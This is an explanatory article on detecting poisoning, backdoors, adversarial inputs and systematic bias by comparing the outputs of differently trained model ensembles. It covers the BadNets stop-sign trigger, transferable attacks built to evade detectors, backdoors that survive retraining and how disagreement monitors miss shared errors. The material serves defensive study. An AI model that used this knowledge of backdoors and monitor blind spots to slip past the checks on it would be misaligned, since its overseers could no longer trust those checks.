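# Comparing differently weighted models to detect attacks and hidden bias in machine learning

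## What disagreement between models can reveal

A machine-learning model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, an algorithm works through examples with known answers and changes the parameters until the model's outputs are close to those answers. Two models trained for the same task can end up with quite different parameters because they started from different random values or had different training data, and they will then give different outputs on some inputs. Some methods in machine-learning security and bias auditing use these differences as evidence, because an attack or bias that has reached only some of the models should make their outputs differ on the inputs it affects. The models being compared are together called an ensemble, and each model is a member.

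Suppose a car has three image classifiers that read road signs. Two were trained on clean photographs, and the third on photographs from a supplier who had pasted a yellow square onto some of the stop signs and relabelled those pictures as speed limits. All three output "stop" for an ordinary stop sign, but if the sign has a yellow note stuck to it, the third outputs "speed limit" while the other two still output "stop". That disagreement alone is a reason to inspect the picture, even if nobody knew about the yellow square beforehand.

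Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built a classifier much like the third one. Using a standard object-detection network and 8,612 images of US traffic signs, they added a yellow square the size of a Post-it note to copies of training images and changed the labels. On ordinary signs the clean network averaged 90.0% accuracy and the tampered one 89.3%, so an accuracy test would hardly separate them. But the tampered network labelled 90.3% of the stop signs with a square as speed limits. In another version of the attack, with randomly chosen wrong labels, the clean network classified 81.3% of the marked stop signs correctly and the tampered one 0.8%. Comparing the two networks would easily reveal a gap that wide. However, the clean network failed on nearly a fifth of the marked stop signs and about one in eight of the ordinary ones, so some of the disagreement would be unrelated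 to the attack.

Researchers used disagreement between models as a signal before these attacks existed. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) proposed training a committee of models on the same data, then asking a teacher who knows the right answers about an input on which the committee splits evenly. In two toy problems, the error fell exponentially with the number of such questions, compared with a slow power-law decline for questions picked at random. *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1992) analysed the method as a filter on a random stream of inputs, which is close to what a security monitor does. *Bagging Predictors* (Breiman, 1996) gave a simple way to get many models from one dataset: draw examples at random with replacement, train a model on each draw, and let the models vote. Breiman's aim was accuracy, and bagging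 reduced misclassifications by 6% to 77% for decision trees. But it needs an unstable learning method, in which a small change in the data can change the model a lot, because a stable method produces nearly identical models that rarely disagree.

### Three meanings of "differently weighted"

The word "weight" has three uses in this literature, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

In the loosest sense, differently weighted models are simply models with different parameters. Every useful ensemble has this property, whatever produced it.

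The word can also refer to the training examples. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto on boosting, a method that trains models one after another with growing emphasis on the examples earlier models got wrong, give the standard form. Ordinary training error counts each of the $N$ examples equally. Weighted training error gives each example its own cost $w_n$:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[h(x_n)\neq t_n]\quad\longrightarrow\quad\sum_{n=1}^{N}w_n\,\mathbb{1}[h(x_n)\neq t_n],\qquad \sum_{n=1}^{N}w_n=1.$$

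Here $h(x_n)$ is the model's output on example $n$, $t_n$ is the correct label, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals one when the two differ and zero otherwise. A weight of zero leaves the example out. Breiman's random draws are a crude version of this weighting, since an example drawn twice counts double and one never drawn counts for nothing. This sense of weighting is the most useful for detecting attacks, because a member trained with zero weight on a poisoned example cannot have learned anything from it.

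Finally, a system that needs a single answer can give each member $m$ a voting weight $a_m$ and output the class with the largest total. Changing $a_m$ can change the combined answer, but it doesn't change the members' own outputs. Voting weights therefore can't create a disagreement, though they can hide one. If the tampered sign reader held 60% of the vote, the car would act on "speed limit", and the combined answer would not show that the other two members disagreed. Anyone who wants to use disagreement must measure it before the vote combines the answers.

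### Attacks and biases, and when they enter

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, classifies attacks by whether they happen during training, when the model learns its parameters, or during deployment, when it runs on new inputs. It excludes flaws that nobody planted. Comparing models cannot distinguish these flaws from attacks, because both can produce the same disagreement between models.

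An *adversarial input* is one that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. The attacker gives it to the model at deployment and does not change the model itself. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), black and white stickers on a real stop sign made a classifier output the attackers' chosen label in 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle.

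*Poisoning* means adding or altering training data to change what the trained model does. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of such attacks, gives the example of an attacker who adds bad samples to the training set of a simple sign classifier until it classifies stop signs in general as speed limits. Any accuracy test would reveal that damage. The survey also describes a targeted version, in which the attacker changes the classifier's decision boundary around one particular stop sign without changing its other answers.

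A *backdoor* is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. The yellow square is one. Backdoors straddle the two stages, and Vassilev and colleagues call them the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data. The attacker plants the behaviour in training and sets it off in deployment. (An outside firm that runs the training can also plant one through the training code.)

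A *spurious correlation* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general, such as the water behind the ducks in a bird classifier's training photos. It usually enters during data collection and can be unintentional. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* describes a backdoor as a strong learned correlation between the trigger and the attacker's label, which makes it a spurious correlation that someone introduced deliberately. Vassilev and colleagues also report a result that, without further assumptions about the attack, backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data. So if models disagree about images with yellow squares, the disagreement can show that one model relies on the square, but not whether someone planted that correlation or it arose by accident.

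*Systematic bias* is error that consistently falls in one direction or on one group. It can come from the data, the labels or the training method. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had language models judge whether claims were true. The models leaned so strongly towards "yes" that, in just over half of the comparisons between two models, their rates of accepting false claims added up to more than 100%.

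### A problem must miss somebody

Every method of this kind depends on one condition. A problem shows as disagreement only if it affects some members and not others.

| Problem | When it enters | What can spare a member |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial input | Deployment | Parameters on which the alteration has little effect |
| Poisoning | Training | Training data without the poisoned examples, or with little weight on them |
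| Backdoor | Training; active when the trigger appears | Clean data and an honest trainer |
| Spurious correlation | Data collection | Data or example weights that break the link between feature and label |
| Systematic bias | Data collection, labelling or training | A different source of data, labels or training method |

With the last four, a defender who controls the training can try to arrange the exposure, for instance by splitting or reweighting the data. Adversarial inputs are harder to handle because every member receives the same altered picture, so detection depends on whether the alteration fools all of them. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) found that stickers that made a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign did not fool the object detectors of the day, as *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts. But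 Vassilev and colleagues describe another attack, ShapeShifter, that was built to evade object detectors. They also note that adversarial inputs often transfer, so an attacker can craft one on a substitute model and then use it against a target whose parameters the attacker has never seen. Some attackers train an ensemble of substitutes for this purpose.

Two consequences follow, and both limit what a comparison can prove.

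Disagreement does not show which model is right. The majority was right about the road sign only because the supplier had compromised just one of the three classifiers. If two had learned from the doctored photographs, the clean one would have seemed to be the compromised one. Majorities can also be wrong when there is no attacker. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 language models scored 84.3% on legal questions, below the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. In Seung and colleagues' committee, the teacher settled every dispute. In practice, a person, a trusted label or some further test has to take the teacher's place.

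Agreement between models does not show that they are right, because they may all have made the same mistake. Evidence suggests that language models often do. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models. Even after they corrected for the models' tendency to answer "yes", both models in a pair accepted the same false claim 13.3% of the time, and as many as 37% of the claims that both accepted were false. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found a mean correlation of 0.77 between their errors, while human forecasters typically show 0.1 to 0.3. The three models tended to miss on the same questions and in the same direction, so using one to check another for bias would have given false reassurance.

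Using better models may make shared errors more common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers. It also found that two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Coming from different companies is therefore poor evidence that two models were exposed to different data.

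None of these three studies involved an attacker, so they are most relevant to shared bias. But the same concern applies to poisoning when models share training data. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use for training. Poisoned data placed there could reach every model in a comparison.

### Three practical situations

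How much a defender can make the models differ depends on what the defender has access to. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* lists four things that matter: the training data, a separate clean dataset for checking, control over the training procedure, and access to the model's parameters. In practice, defenders tend to be in one of three positions.

Some defenders hold the training data and suspect that part of it is bad. This is the strongest position, since they can train as many models as their computing resources allow and decide which examples each one gets. The approach is old in network security. Vassilev and colleagues credit earlier work with the first procedure for cleaning an unlabelled dataset, which took a majority vote among models trained on different subsets of network traffic, and they cite other work that used the variance of an ensemble's predictions. However, there may be no clean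 model to compare against. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, call this the embedded scenario, in which the poison may have been there from the start and neither time stamps nor records of origin identify a subset that is certain to be clean. Training on subsets then helps only if the poison is sparse or uneven enough that some subsets contain none.

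Others run finished models on a stream of inputs and must decide quickly whether each input is safe to act on, and every false alarm takes up somebody's time. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing web pages, an ensemble whose members examine different aspects of a page's image. It passes uncertain cases to human analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, researchers identified 100 adversarial inputs, or about 2%. Most of the attackers' tricks were simple, such as cropping or blurring. The system flagged uncertainty in general rather than disagreement between models, but analysts working with any such filter should expect to review many cases for each attack they find.

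Detection is hardest for someone who receives a finished model without its training data. The usual check, as Gu and colleagues describe it, is to accept the model if it is accurate enough on held-out examples, but a competent attacker makes sure that it is. *No Trust Issues Here* (2025) reports on a contest to tell clean networks from backdoored ones using only their parameters and a clean sample the size of 1% of the training set. The winning team started from an existing method that was right about 60% of the time. For language models, *ToxScreen* (2026) sorts the available methods by the access they need. Some need only the model's outputs, often with a trusted second model as auditor. Others examine its internal representations, and some try to extract memorised poisoned examples from its parameters.

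A recipient who wants to compare a suspect model with another needs one with a separate history, and retraining the suspect model on clean data does not produce one. Gu and colleagues took their tampered US network and retrained its final layers on clean photographs of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The retrained network scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, while a network retrained from a clean original scored 72.7% and 70.2%, so the backdoor had survived in weakened form. Two users who start from the same tampered download can therefore end up with models that fail on the same signs, and comparing those models may not reveal the backdoor.

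## Making the models differ

Training usually minimises a loss, a number that grows as the model's outputs move away from the correct answers, rather than the plain count of mistakes used earlier. Its weighted version has the same form, with the model's parameters written as $\theta$:

$$L_w(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big),$$

where $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's output on example $i$, $y_i$ is the label, $\ell$ is the loss on that one example and $w_i\ge 0$ is the example weight. Someone building an ensemble can give each member a different list of weights, and most standard designs amount to a rule for filling in that list.

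If every weight is 1, the members can differ only through chance in training, mainly the random starting parameters and the order of the training examples. An ensemble of neural networks made this way is called a deep ensemble. Weights of 0 or 1 restrict each member to a subset of the data. In a bootstrap sample, as used in Breiman's bagging, each example's weight is the number of times it was drawn in $N$ draws. A large weight on chosen examples makes errors on them count more in the training loss.

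### Six photographs

For example, a training set might contain six photographs of stop signs with a yellow note stuck on them. Photographs 1 to 4 have the right label, but the supplier has relabelled 5 and 6 as speed limits. The model is a single number $\theta$, the probability it gives to "speed limit" for any such sign. With the usual logarithmic loss, the best $\theta$ is the weighted share of speed-limit labels, $(w_5+w_6)/\sum_i w_i$, where $w_i$ is the weight of photograph $i$. The model outputs "speed limit" if that share is above one half.

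| Design | Weights of photographs 1–6 | $\theta$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, any random start | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.33 | Stop |
| Subset of the first three | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Stop |
| Subset of the last three | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.67 | Speed limit |
| Bootstrap sample (drew 2, 3, 5, 5, 6, 6) | 0, 1, 1, 0, 2, 2 | 0.67 | Speed limit |
| Large weight on photograph 6 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 5 | 0.60 | Speed limit |

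Random starts make no difference here because this loss has only one minimum. A neural network's loss has many, so different starts lead to different models, but all of them are still trained on photographs 5 and 6. Only the member in the second row was trained without either photograph.

Large weights make models differ less reliably than the table suggests. A network big enough to fit all six labels can bring the loss close to zero for any positive weights, so a weight of 5 may produce much the same model as a weight of 1. A weight of 0 is different because the network doesn't have to fit that example.

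A bootstrap sample of the six photographs misses both bad examples with probability $(4/6)^6$, or about 9%, and a random subset of three misses them 20% of the time. In a large dataset with $k$ bad examples, the chance of missing all of them is roughly $e^{-k}$ for a bootstrap sample and $(1-q)^k$ for a random subset containing a fraction $q$ of the data. With 50 bad examples, a member could train on only 1.4% of the data to have an even chance of avoiding them all. Bootstrap samples are therefore a weak defence against more than a handful of poisoned examples, and small subsets produce worse models. Disjoint subsets give a firmer guarantee, because each bad example reaches only one member.

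Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, note that bagging usually harms ensembles of large networks, which is one reason people who want accuracy rely on random starting parameters instead. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found that changing only the starting parameters or only the data order gave most of the benefit of changing both.

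In language models, however, the disagreement from random starts shrinks with size. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measures this disagreement as spread, the amount by which pooling the members' predictions lowers the loss below that of the average member. In four public model families with several random starts, the paper's fitted curves imply that spread falls by 27% to 37% for each tenfold increase in parameters. The loss that remains after pooling, which includes the members' shared errors, falls faster, by 42% to 53%. Larger models would then disagree less, but their disagreement would reveal a larger share of their errors. The 42% to 53% range depends on an estimate of how unpredictable the text itself is, and it describes ordinary text, with no attacker involved.

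### Differences that example weights cannot make

Members can also differ in architecture, input features, pretraining data, and developer, none of which appear in the list of weights.

Changing the architecture seems to make models differ more than small changes in training do. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) compared 261 models for predicting brain activity, all adapted from pretrained networks. Those with a different base network or output stage made noticeably different errors from the rest, while a new random seed or data subset changed little. Although nobody forced the models to differ, the more unusual ones tended to be weaker (a correlation of 0.74).

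Giving the members different input features separates them more directly. If one member uses only a web page's text and another uses only its image, changing the image cannot affect the first. The phishing detector described earlier used a limited version of this idea, with members that examined different aspects of one picture.

A model adapted from an existing base keeps much of what the base learned, so setting an example's weight to zero during adaptation cannot remove it if it was already in the pretraining data. Using models from different developers only partly reduces shared errors. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, fitted error correlations to language models' answers to medical questions. The correlations were about 0.7 to 0.8 for models from the same family and 0.4 to 0.5 across families. On a general-knowledge test, they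 were about 0.8 within families and 0.6 to 0.7 across them.

### Rewarding disagreement during training

Instead of hoping that members will differ, a designer can add a reward for it to the loss. The classic version is negative correlation learning, which Liu and Yao proposed in 1999. For numerical outputs, member $m$ minimises

$$(f_m-y)^2-\lambda\,(f_m-\bar f)^2,$$

where $\bar f$ is the average output of the ensemble and $\lambda$ sets the size of the reward. The second term lowers a member's loss when its output is far from the average. At $\lambda=1$, the mean of these losses over all members equals $(\bar f-y)^2$, so only the average has to be right. Two members that output 4 and 16 when the truth is 10 would then score perfectly. They would also set off any disagreement alarm on a harmless input.

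Another approach targets adversarial inputs. For each member, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows which small change to the pixels would raise the loss fastest. If two members' gradients point the same way, one alteration can fool both. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, measured the alignment of each pair by the cosine of the angle between their gradients $g_a$ and $g_b$, and combined the pairs into one penalty:

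$$\mathrm{GAL}=\log\sum_{a<b}\exp\big(\cos(g_a,g_b)\big).$$

The sum smoothly approximates the largest cosine, so the penalty acts mostly on the most closely aligned pair. The training loss is the members' average loss plus half the penalty.

The test used five-member ensembles and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker knew the training data and architecture but not the parameters, so crafted the alterations on a separate five-member ensemble. For one type of network, the penalty raised accuracy under the most damaging of five attacks from 8.6% to 50.0%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 88.9% to 84.0%. When the attacker could change each pixel three times as much, the penalty raised accuracy only from 3.2% to 11.7%. Mixing architectures without the penalty barely helped, with accuracy of 10.6% under the most damaging attack at the smaller pixel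 limit, although the attacker's ensemble used the same mix of architectures.

A rival method, training on adversarial images prepared in advance from another model, did better and lost less clean accuracy. Its accuracy was 65.9% under the worst of the smaller attacks, and its clean accuracy fell by only one point. Using both methods gave 71.3%.

Bui, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness*, object that misaligned gradients do not protect against an attacker who knows the parameters, and that the method is hard to extend beyond two members. The five-member results count against the second complaint, at least for small images. Their own experiment with two-member ensembles bears on the first. Under attack by someone with full access, an older diversity method left both members wrong on 49.5% of images and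 exactly one wrong on 24.8%. Bui and colleagues' method trains each member on adversarial inputs made for itself and for its partner. It also left both wrong on 49.5% of images, but reduced the cases with one wrong member to 10.7%. Combined accuracy rose from 42.9% to 45.5%. That is progress for a classifier, but a monitor that relies on disagreement would have less to work with. (Two wrong members may still output different wrong labels, so some of the 49.5% could be detectable.)

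### What forced diversity costs

In a 2023 paper, Abe and colleagues ran the larger test of diversity rewards, training 574 ensembles on four image datasets with four ways of encouraging or discouraging disagreement. Encouraging disagreement improved 73% of the 86 ensembles of small networks. Among 134 ensembles of large networks, it made 61% worse and had no significant effect on 29%. On ImageNet, a dataset of everyday photographs, an ensemble of three networks scored 71.49% with ordinary training, 71.10% with a moderate reward for disagreement and 70.16% with a strong one.

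Rewarding ensemble members for disagreeing can hurt detection as well as accuracy. A large network classifies most images correctly and confidently. When two members are both correct and confident about an image, making them differ means making at least one of them wrong or less confident. The reward cannot target only the images that the ensemble will later get wrong, and in practice an ordinary ensemble correctly classified most of the images on which the reward raised disagreement. Each of those images could cause a false alarm in a monitor that relies on disagreement.

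The pattern also holds in small language models. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues split a run in two late in training and rewarded one branch for differing from the other. Across four model sizes, this multiplied the spread by 2.3 to 2.7, but the increase in the members' own loss cancelled 93% to 106% of the gain. Two runs with separate random starts had even more spread and better members. Anyone who can train models separately should probably do that before adding such a reward.

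*LoMETab* (2026) found one exception. It studied tabular-data ensembles whose members share most of their parameters, and accuracy broadly improved as diversity rose. Such members start out nearly identical, so they benefit more from being made to differ.

### Would one larger model do as well?

The money spent on several models could instead train one larger model. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) compared four copies of a standard image network, ResNet-18, with one network four times as wide. Both options had a Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities) of 0.084 on ordinary test images and 0.210 on a newly collected set. They also improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 between their gains.

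A second result in that paper weakens the case for using disagreement as an alarm. Ensembles disagreed more about images unlike their training data, but the extra disagreement almost vanished when Abe and colleagues compared images on which the individual members were equally uncertain. For unfamiliar images, then, random starts added little information beyond one model's own confidence. Ensembles with mixed architectures were also no more robust than single models of the same accuracy.

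Theoretical work supports this for a simplified kind of network called a random-feature model, in which the inner layer is random and training sets only the final one. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) proves that an infinite ensemble of such models, each large enough to fit its training data exactly, makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. The variance between members measures how far a small model's prediction typically lies from that of the infinitely wide one, so it shows where more capacity would change the prediction, which is not necessarily where the data are wrong.

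Recent language-model results are more favourable to ensembles, mainly when training data are scarce. Kim and colleagues trained models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words). They estimated that no single model, however large, could get below a loss of 3.43, while an ensemble of 300-million-parameter models could approach 3.34, and three members were enough to beat 3.43. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) also found that ensembles beat larger single models when training repeats a fixed corpus.

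Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that, with matched budgets and less repetition, most ensembles still lost to one larger model. They predict from their curves that pairs will eventually win, but the estimated crossing point ranges from 20 billion parameters per member in one family to more than a quadrillion in another. Their results also qualify the discouraging finding about disagreement as an alarm. At the largest sizes in four public families, the spread between models predicted where a model's avoidable error lay better than the model's own uncertainty did. Spread explained 27% to 54% of the variation, compared with 10% to 27% for uncertainty.

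None of these studies included a compromised member, so they provide limited evidence about security. A single large model trained on the supplier's doctored photographs will have learned the yellow square, and there is no clean model to compare it with. Accuracy is a good reason to prefer the larger model, but it doesn't justify giving up on comparison.

### The price of several models, and cheaper substitutes

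*On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) notes that training, storing and running $k$ separate models takes roughly $k$ times the resources of one. The models can be trained in parallel, but a monitor has to run all of them on every input. Several techniques use fewer resources by making the models share something, but whatever they share can also lead them to make the same errors.

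The cheapest option is dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's internal units. Running one trained network several times with different units off gives several outputs. It saves all the extra training, though not the repeated runs. In tests on image-generating models, *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) found that it performed no better than a deep ensemble and often worse. Every output comes from the same trained parameters, so a backdoor is present in all of them to start with. (Adding random noise to a finished model's parameters starts from the same position.)

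Snapshots are copies saved at different points of one training run. A close relative is late branching, where several copies continue from one partly trained model. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured what branching loses, using models of up to 170 million parameters. If $s$ is the shared fraction of training, the fraction of spread lost is about

$$0.857\,s^{0.445}.$$

Sharing the first half of training therefore saves a quarter of the compute needed to train a pair, which is too little to justify losing about 63% of the spread. Branching very early keeps most of the spread but saves hardly any compute. *Noisy Deep Ensemble* (2025) added random noise to the parameters of copies of a trained network, then trained the copies further. They disagreed slightly more than snapshots did and were slightly less accurate than a normally trained network.

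For large language models, the usual way to reduce training is the low-rank adapter (LoRA), a pair of small matrices added to a layer of a frozen base model. Only these matrices need training, so many ensemble members can share one base. But adapters typically stay close to the base, as *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026) points out, and they vary much less than independently trained models. In Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' tests, pairs of adapters kept only 9% to 18% of the spread of independently trained models, while full retraining from the same starting point kept 25% to 38%. Running the ensemble also still takes a lot of compute because each member needs its own evaluation, as *ST-LoRA* (2026) notes of such methods in general.

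Distillation trains one model to imitate the pooled output of many, and Kim and colleagues kept 83% of the benefit of eight models in a single one. But a defender who distils an ensemble and discards the original models can no longer check where they disagree.

### Choosing members from a pool

Often the models already exist, and we only need to choose which few to run. Turkmen and colleagues prove that picking the most accurate models is best if their errors are independent. When errors are correlated, the third-best model may add little to the best two.

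Their alternative starts with the most informative model and then repeatedly adds the one with the largest

$$\Delta(j\mid S)=I(Y;X_j\mid X_S).$$

Here $Y$ is the right answer, $X_j$ is the candidate's answer and $X_S$ are the answers of the models already chosen. The conditional mutual information $I$ measures how much the candidate's answer reduces the remaining uncertainty about $Y$. Estimating it requires a set of questions with known answers.

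They tested the rule with 12 language models on 8,366 true-or-false medical questions, using 80% to estimate the information and the rest to measure error. Five models chosen by the rule gave 16.3% error, against 17.0% for the five most accurate. The first four models chosen by accuracy were all from OpenAI. In one representative run, the information rule chose two of those and added Qwen, Kimi and Gemini models. A third rule, which penalised overlap between answers more crudely, chose a model with 66.0% accuracy as its second member, and its error levelled off at around 17.3%. So choosing different models helped only when the models were also accurate, and it reduced error only modestly.

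Adding members also has a limit. If all models have accuracy $\alpha$ and the same error correlation $\rho$ in Turkmen and colleagues' model, even an infinite number of them leaves an error rate of

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 80% accuracy and a correlation of 0.55, the average on the medical questions, that comes to about 13%. For a defender there is a further catch: the rule selects models that add information on ordinary questions, and two models can differ on those while sharing the same backdoor.

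### Which difference for which problem

The choice of design should follow from the suspected problem, because a difference that exposes one may do nothing for another.

| Problem | Difference that can expose it | Reason | Difference likely to leave it hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Zero weight on different examples for different members | A member cannot learn from examples it never trained on | Random starts on the same data |
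| Adversarial input | Different input features, or gradients that point in different directions | An alteration that raises one member's loss need not raise another's | Dropout or adapters on one base, which leave most parameters in common |
| Backdoor | Separate data, trainer and base model | The trigger has no planted meaning for a model that never learned it | Retraining or adapting copies of the same suspect model |
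| Systematic bias, including spurious correlations | Example weights that break the link between feature and label, or data and labels from another source | The member can no longer reduce its loss by relying on the same feature or slanted labels | A new architecture trained on the same slanted labels |

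## Scoring disagreement and estimating what it misses

A monitor runs the members on each input, reduces their outputs to a disagreement score and raises an alarm if the score is too high. The alarms point to inputs that someone should check. Errors that pass without an alarm are harder to count, because the members agreed on those inputs.

### Three disagreement scores

The simplest score is the vote split, the share of members whose answer differs from the most common one. It needs only the answers, so it works even for a language model that returns nothing but text. However, it ignores how confident each member is.

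If the members output probabilities, a monitor can use entropy, which measures how undecided a set of probabilities is. For a member $m$ that gives probability $p_m(c)$ to class $c$,

$$H(p_m)=-\sum_c p_m(c)\log_2 p_m(c).$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability. With two classes it peaks at 1 bit, when the odds are even. One common score averages the probabilities of all $M$ members into $\bar p$ and takes the entropy of that average, $H(\bar p)$. Another, mutual information, then subtracts the members' average entropy:

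$$I=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m).$$

Mutual information measures how much knowing which member produced an output would help in guessing that output. It is zero if every member gives the same probabilities, no matter how uncertain they all are.

Suppose the car now has five sign readers and meets two stop signs. Snow covers most of the first, and none of the readers can identify it with much confidence. The second is clear but has a yellow note on it.

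| Picture | Probability of "stop" from each member | Vote split | Entropy of the average | Members' average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow-covered sign | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Clear sign with a yellow note | 0.97, 0.97, 0.97, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.19 | 0.78 |

An ensemble's vote can split three to two on a picture that is unclear to every member and also on one where confident members conflict. The entropy of the averaged prediction can be nearly the same for both pictures. Of these three measures, only mutual information distinguishes them. Conflict between confident members is the better sign of an attack.

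Entropy performs even worse if only one of the five members is compromised. With four members at 0.97 and one at 0.03, the entropy of the average is 0.76 bits and the mutual information is 0.56 bits. An alarm threshold of 0.9 bits of entropy would flag the snow but miss the yellow note.

Mutual information is reliable only when the members' probabilities are well calibrated. If overconfident members also gave the snow-covered sign probabilities of 0.97 or 0.03, its scores would look just like those of the second picture. If all five members give a stop sign a 0.03 probability of being one, the error doesn't show in any of the scores, because the vote split and mutual information are zero and the entropy is only 0.19.

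### Setting an alarm threshold

The threshold should come from harmless inputs that no member trained on. The operator runs all the members on $n$ such inputs, sorts the scores and takes the $k$-th highest as the threshold. If later harmless inputs come from the same source, each has a $k/(n+1)$ chance of scoring above the threshold. The 100th highest of 1,999 scores therefore gives a false alarm rate of 5% on average, and the true rate for any one threshold will usually lie between 4% and 6%. With the same number of inputs, a target of 0.1% would set the threshold at the second-highest score, which could be very different in another sample.

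A threshold set on training data would be too low for new inputs, because large networks fit most of their training examples and the members rarely disagree about them. Attacks hidden among the supposedly clean inputs have the opposite effect, because their high scores raise the threshold and later attacks pass under it. Ordinary conditions can also change. If the operator collected the clean pictures in summer, the first snowfall may set off repeated false alarms from an entropy score.

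The vote split also limits the choice of false alarm rate, because with five members and two classes it can only be 0, 0.2 or 0.4. If 8% of clean pictures have at least one dissenting member and 2% have two, the operator can choose a rate of 8% or 2% but nothing in between.

Even with a well-chosen threshold, most alarms will be false if attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 inputs are attacks, and the monitor catches 70% of them with a false alarm rate of 5%. It raises 70 true alarms and 4,995 false ones, so about 1.4% of its alarms are real. (For the phishing detector described earlier, the figure was about 2%.) Attacks are still about 14 times as common among the flagged inputs as among all inputs. The alarms are therefore useful if checking one takes little effort, for instance if the car only has to slow down and take another picture.

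Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random bad input above a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. AUROC doesn't account for how rare bad inputs are, so it can make a detector look better than it will be in use. If the scores of good and bad inputs follow bell curves of equal width, the monitor in this example has an AUROC of about 0.94. If its threshold were raised until only 70 false alarms remained, it would catch about 15 of the 100 bad inputs.

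A second check on the flagged inputs does more. If it also catches 70% and falsely flags 5%, then 49 true alarms and about 250 false ones remain, so about one in six is real. This assumes the second check's errors are independent of the first's.

### What a second model leaves hidden

Take two models that answer yes-or-no questions, with error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$. When both are wrong they give the same answer, so no disagreement appears. Gorbett and colleagues express the rate of these shared errors as

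$$S=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the error correlation, which is the correlation between two variables, one for each model, that equal 1 when the model errs and 0 otherwise. The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation.

Coverage is the share of the more accurate model's errors that the other model exposes by disagreeing:

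$$C=1-\frac{S}{\min(p_1,p_2)}.$$

For error rates of 10% and 5%, the formulas give:

| Error correlation | Shared errors (share of all questions) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 77% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 25% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5.0% | 0% |

The models are equally accurate in every row, so their error rates alone don't determine coverage, which can be anywhere from 0% to 90%, or higher if the models' errors are negatively correlated. Coverage also depends on the second model's accuracy. With the correlation held at 0.3, coverage is 28% if the second model errs 20% of the time and about 67% if it errs 5% of the time.

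With more than two possible answers, both models can be wrong and still disagree. If they give the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, coverage at a correlation of 0.3 rises from 51% to 70%.

Estimating $\rho$ takes labelled data. In 1,000 labelled questions, models with error rates of 10% and 5% should share about 5 errors if they are independent and about 25 if the correlation is 0.3, a difference that is easy to see. If the error rates are 1% and 0.5%, the better model will make only about 5 errors in the same sample. A correlation of 0.3 would then produce roughly two shared errors, too few for a useful estimate. The estimate also describes only ordinary mistakes. An attacker who designs an input to fool every model can make them all fail on it, even if their errors are usually independent.

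### Programs written by separate teams

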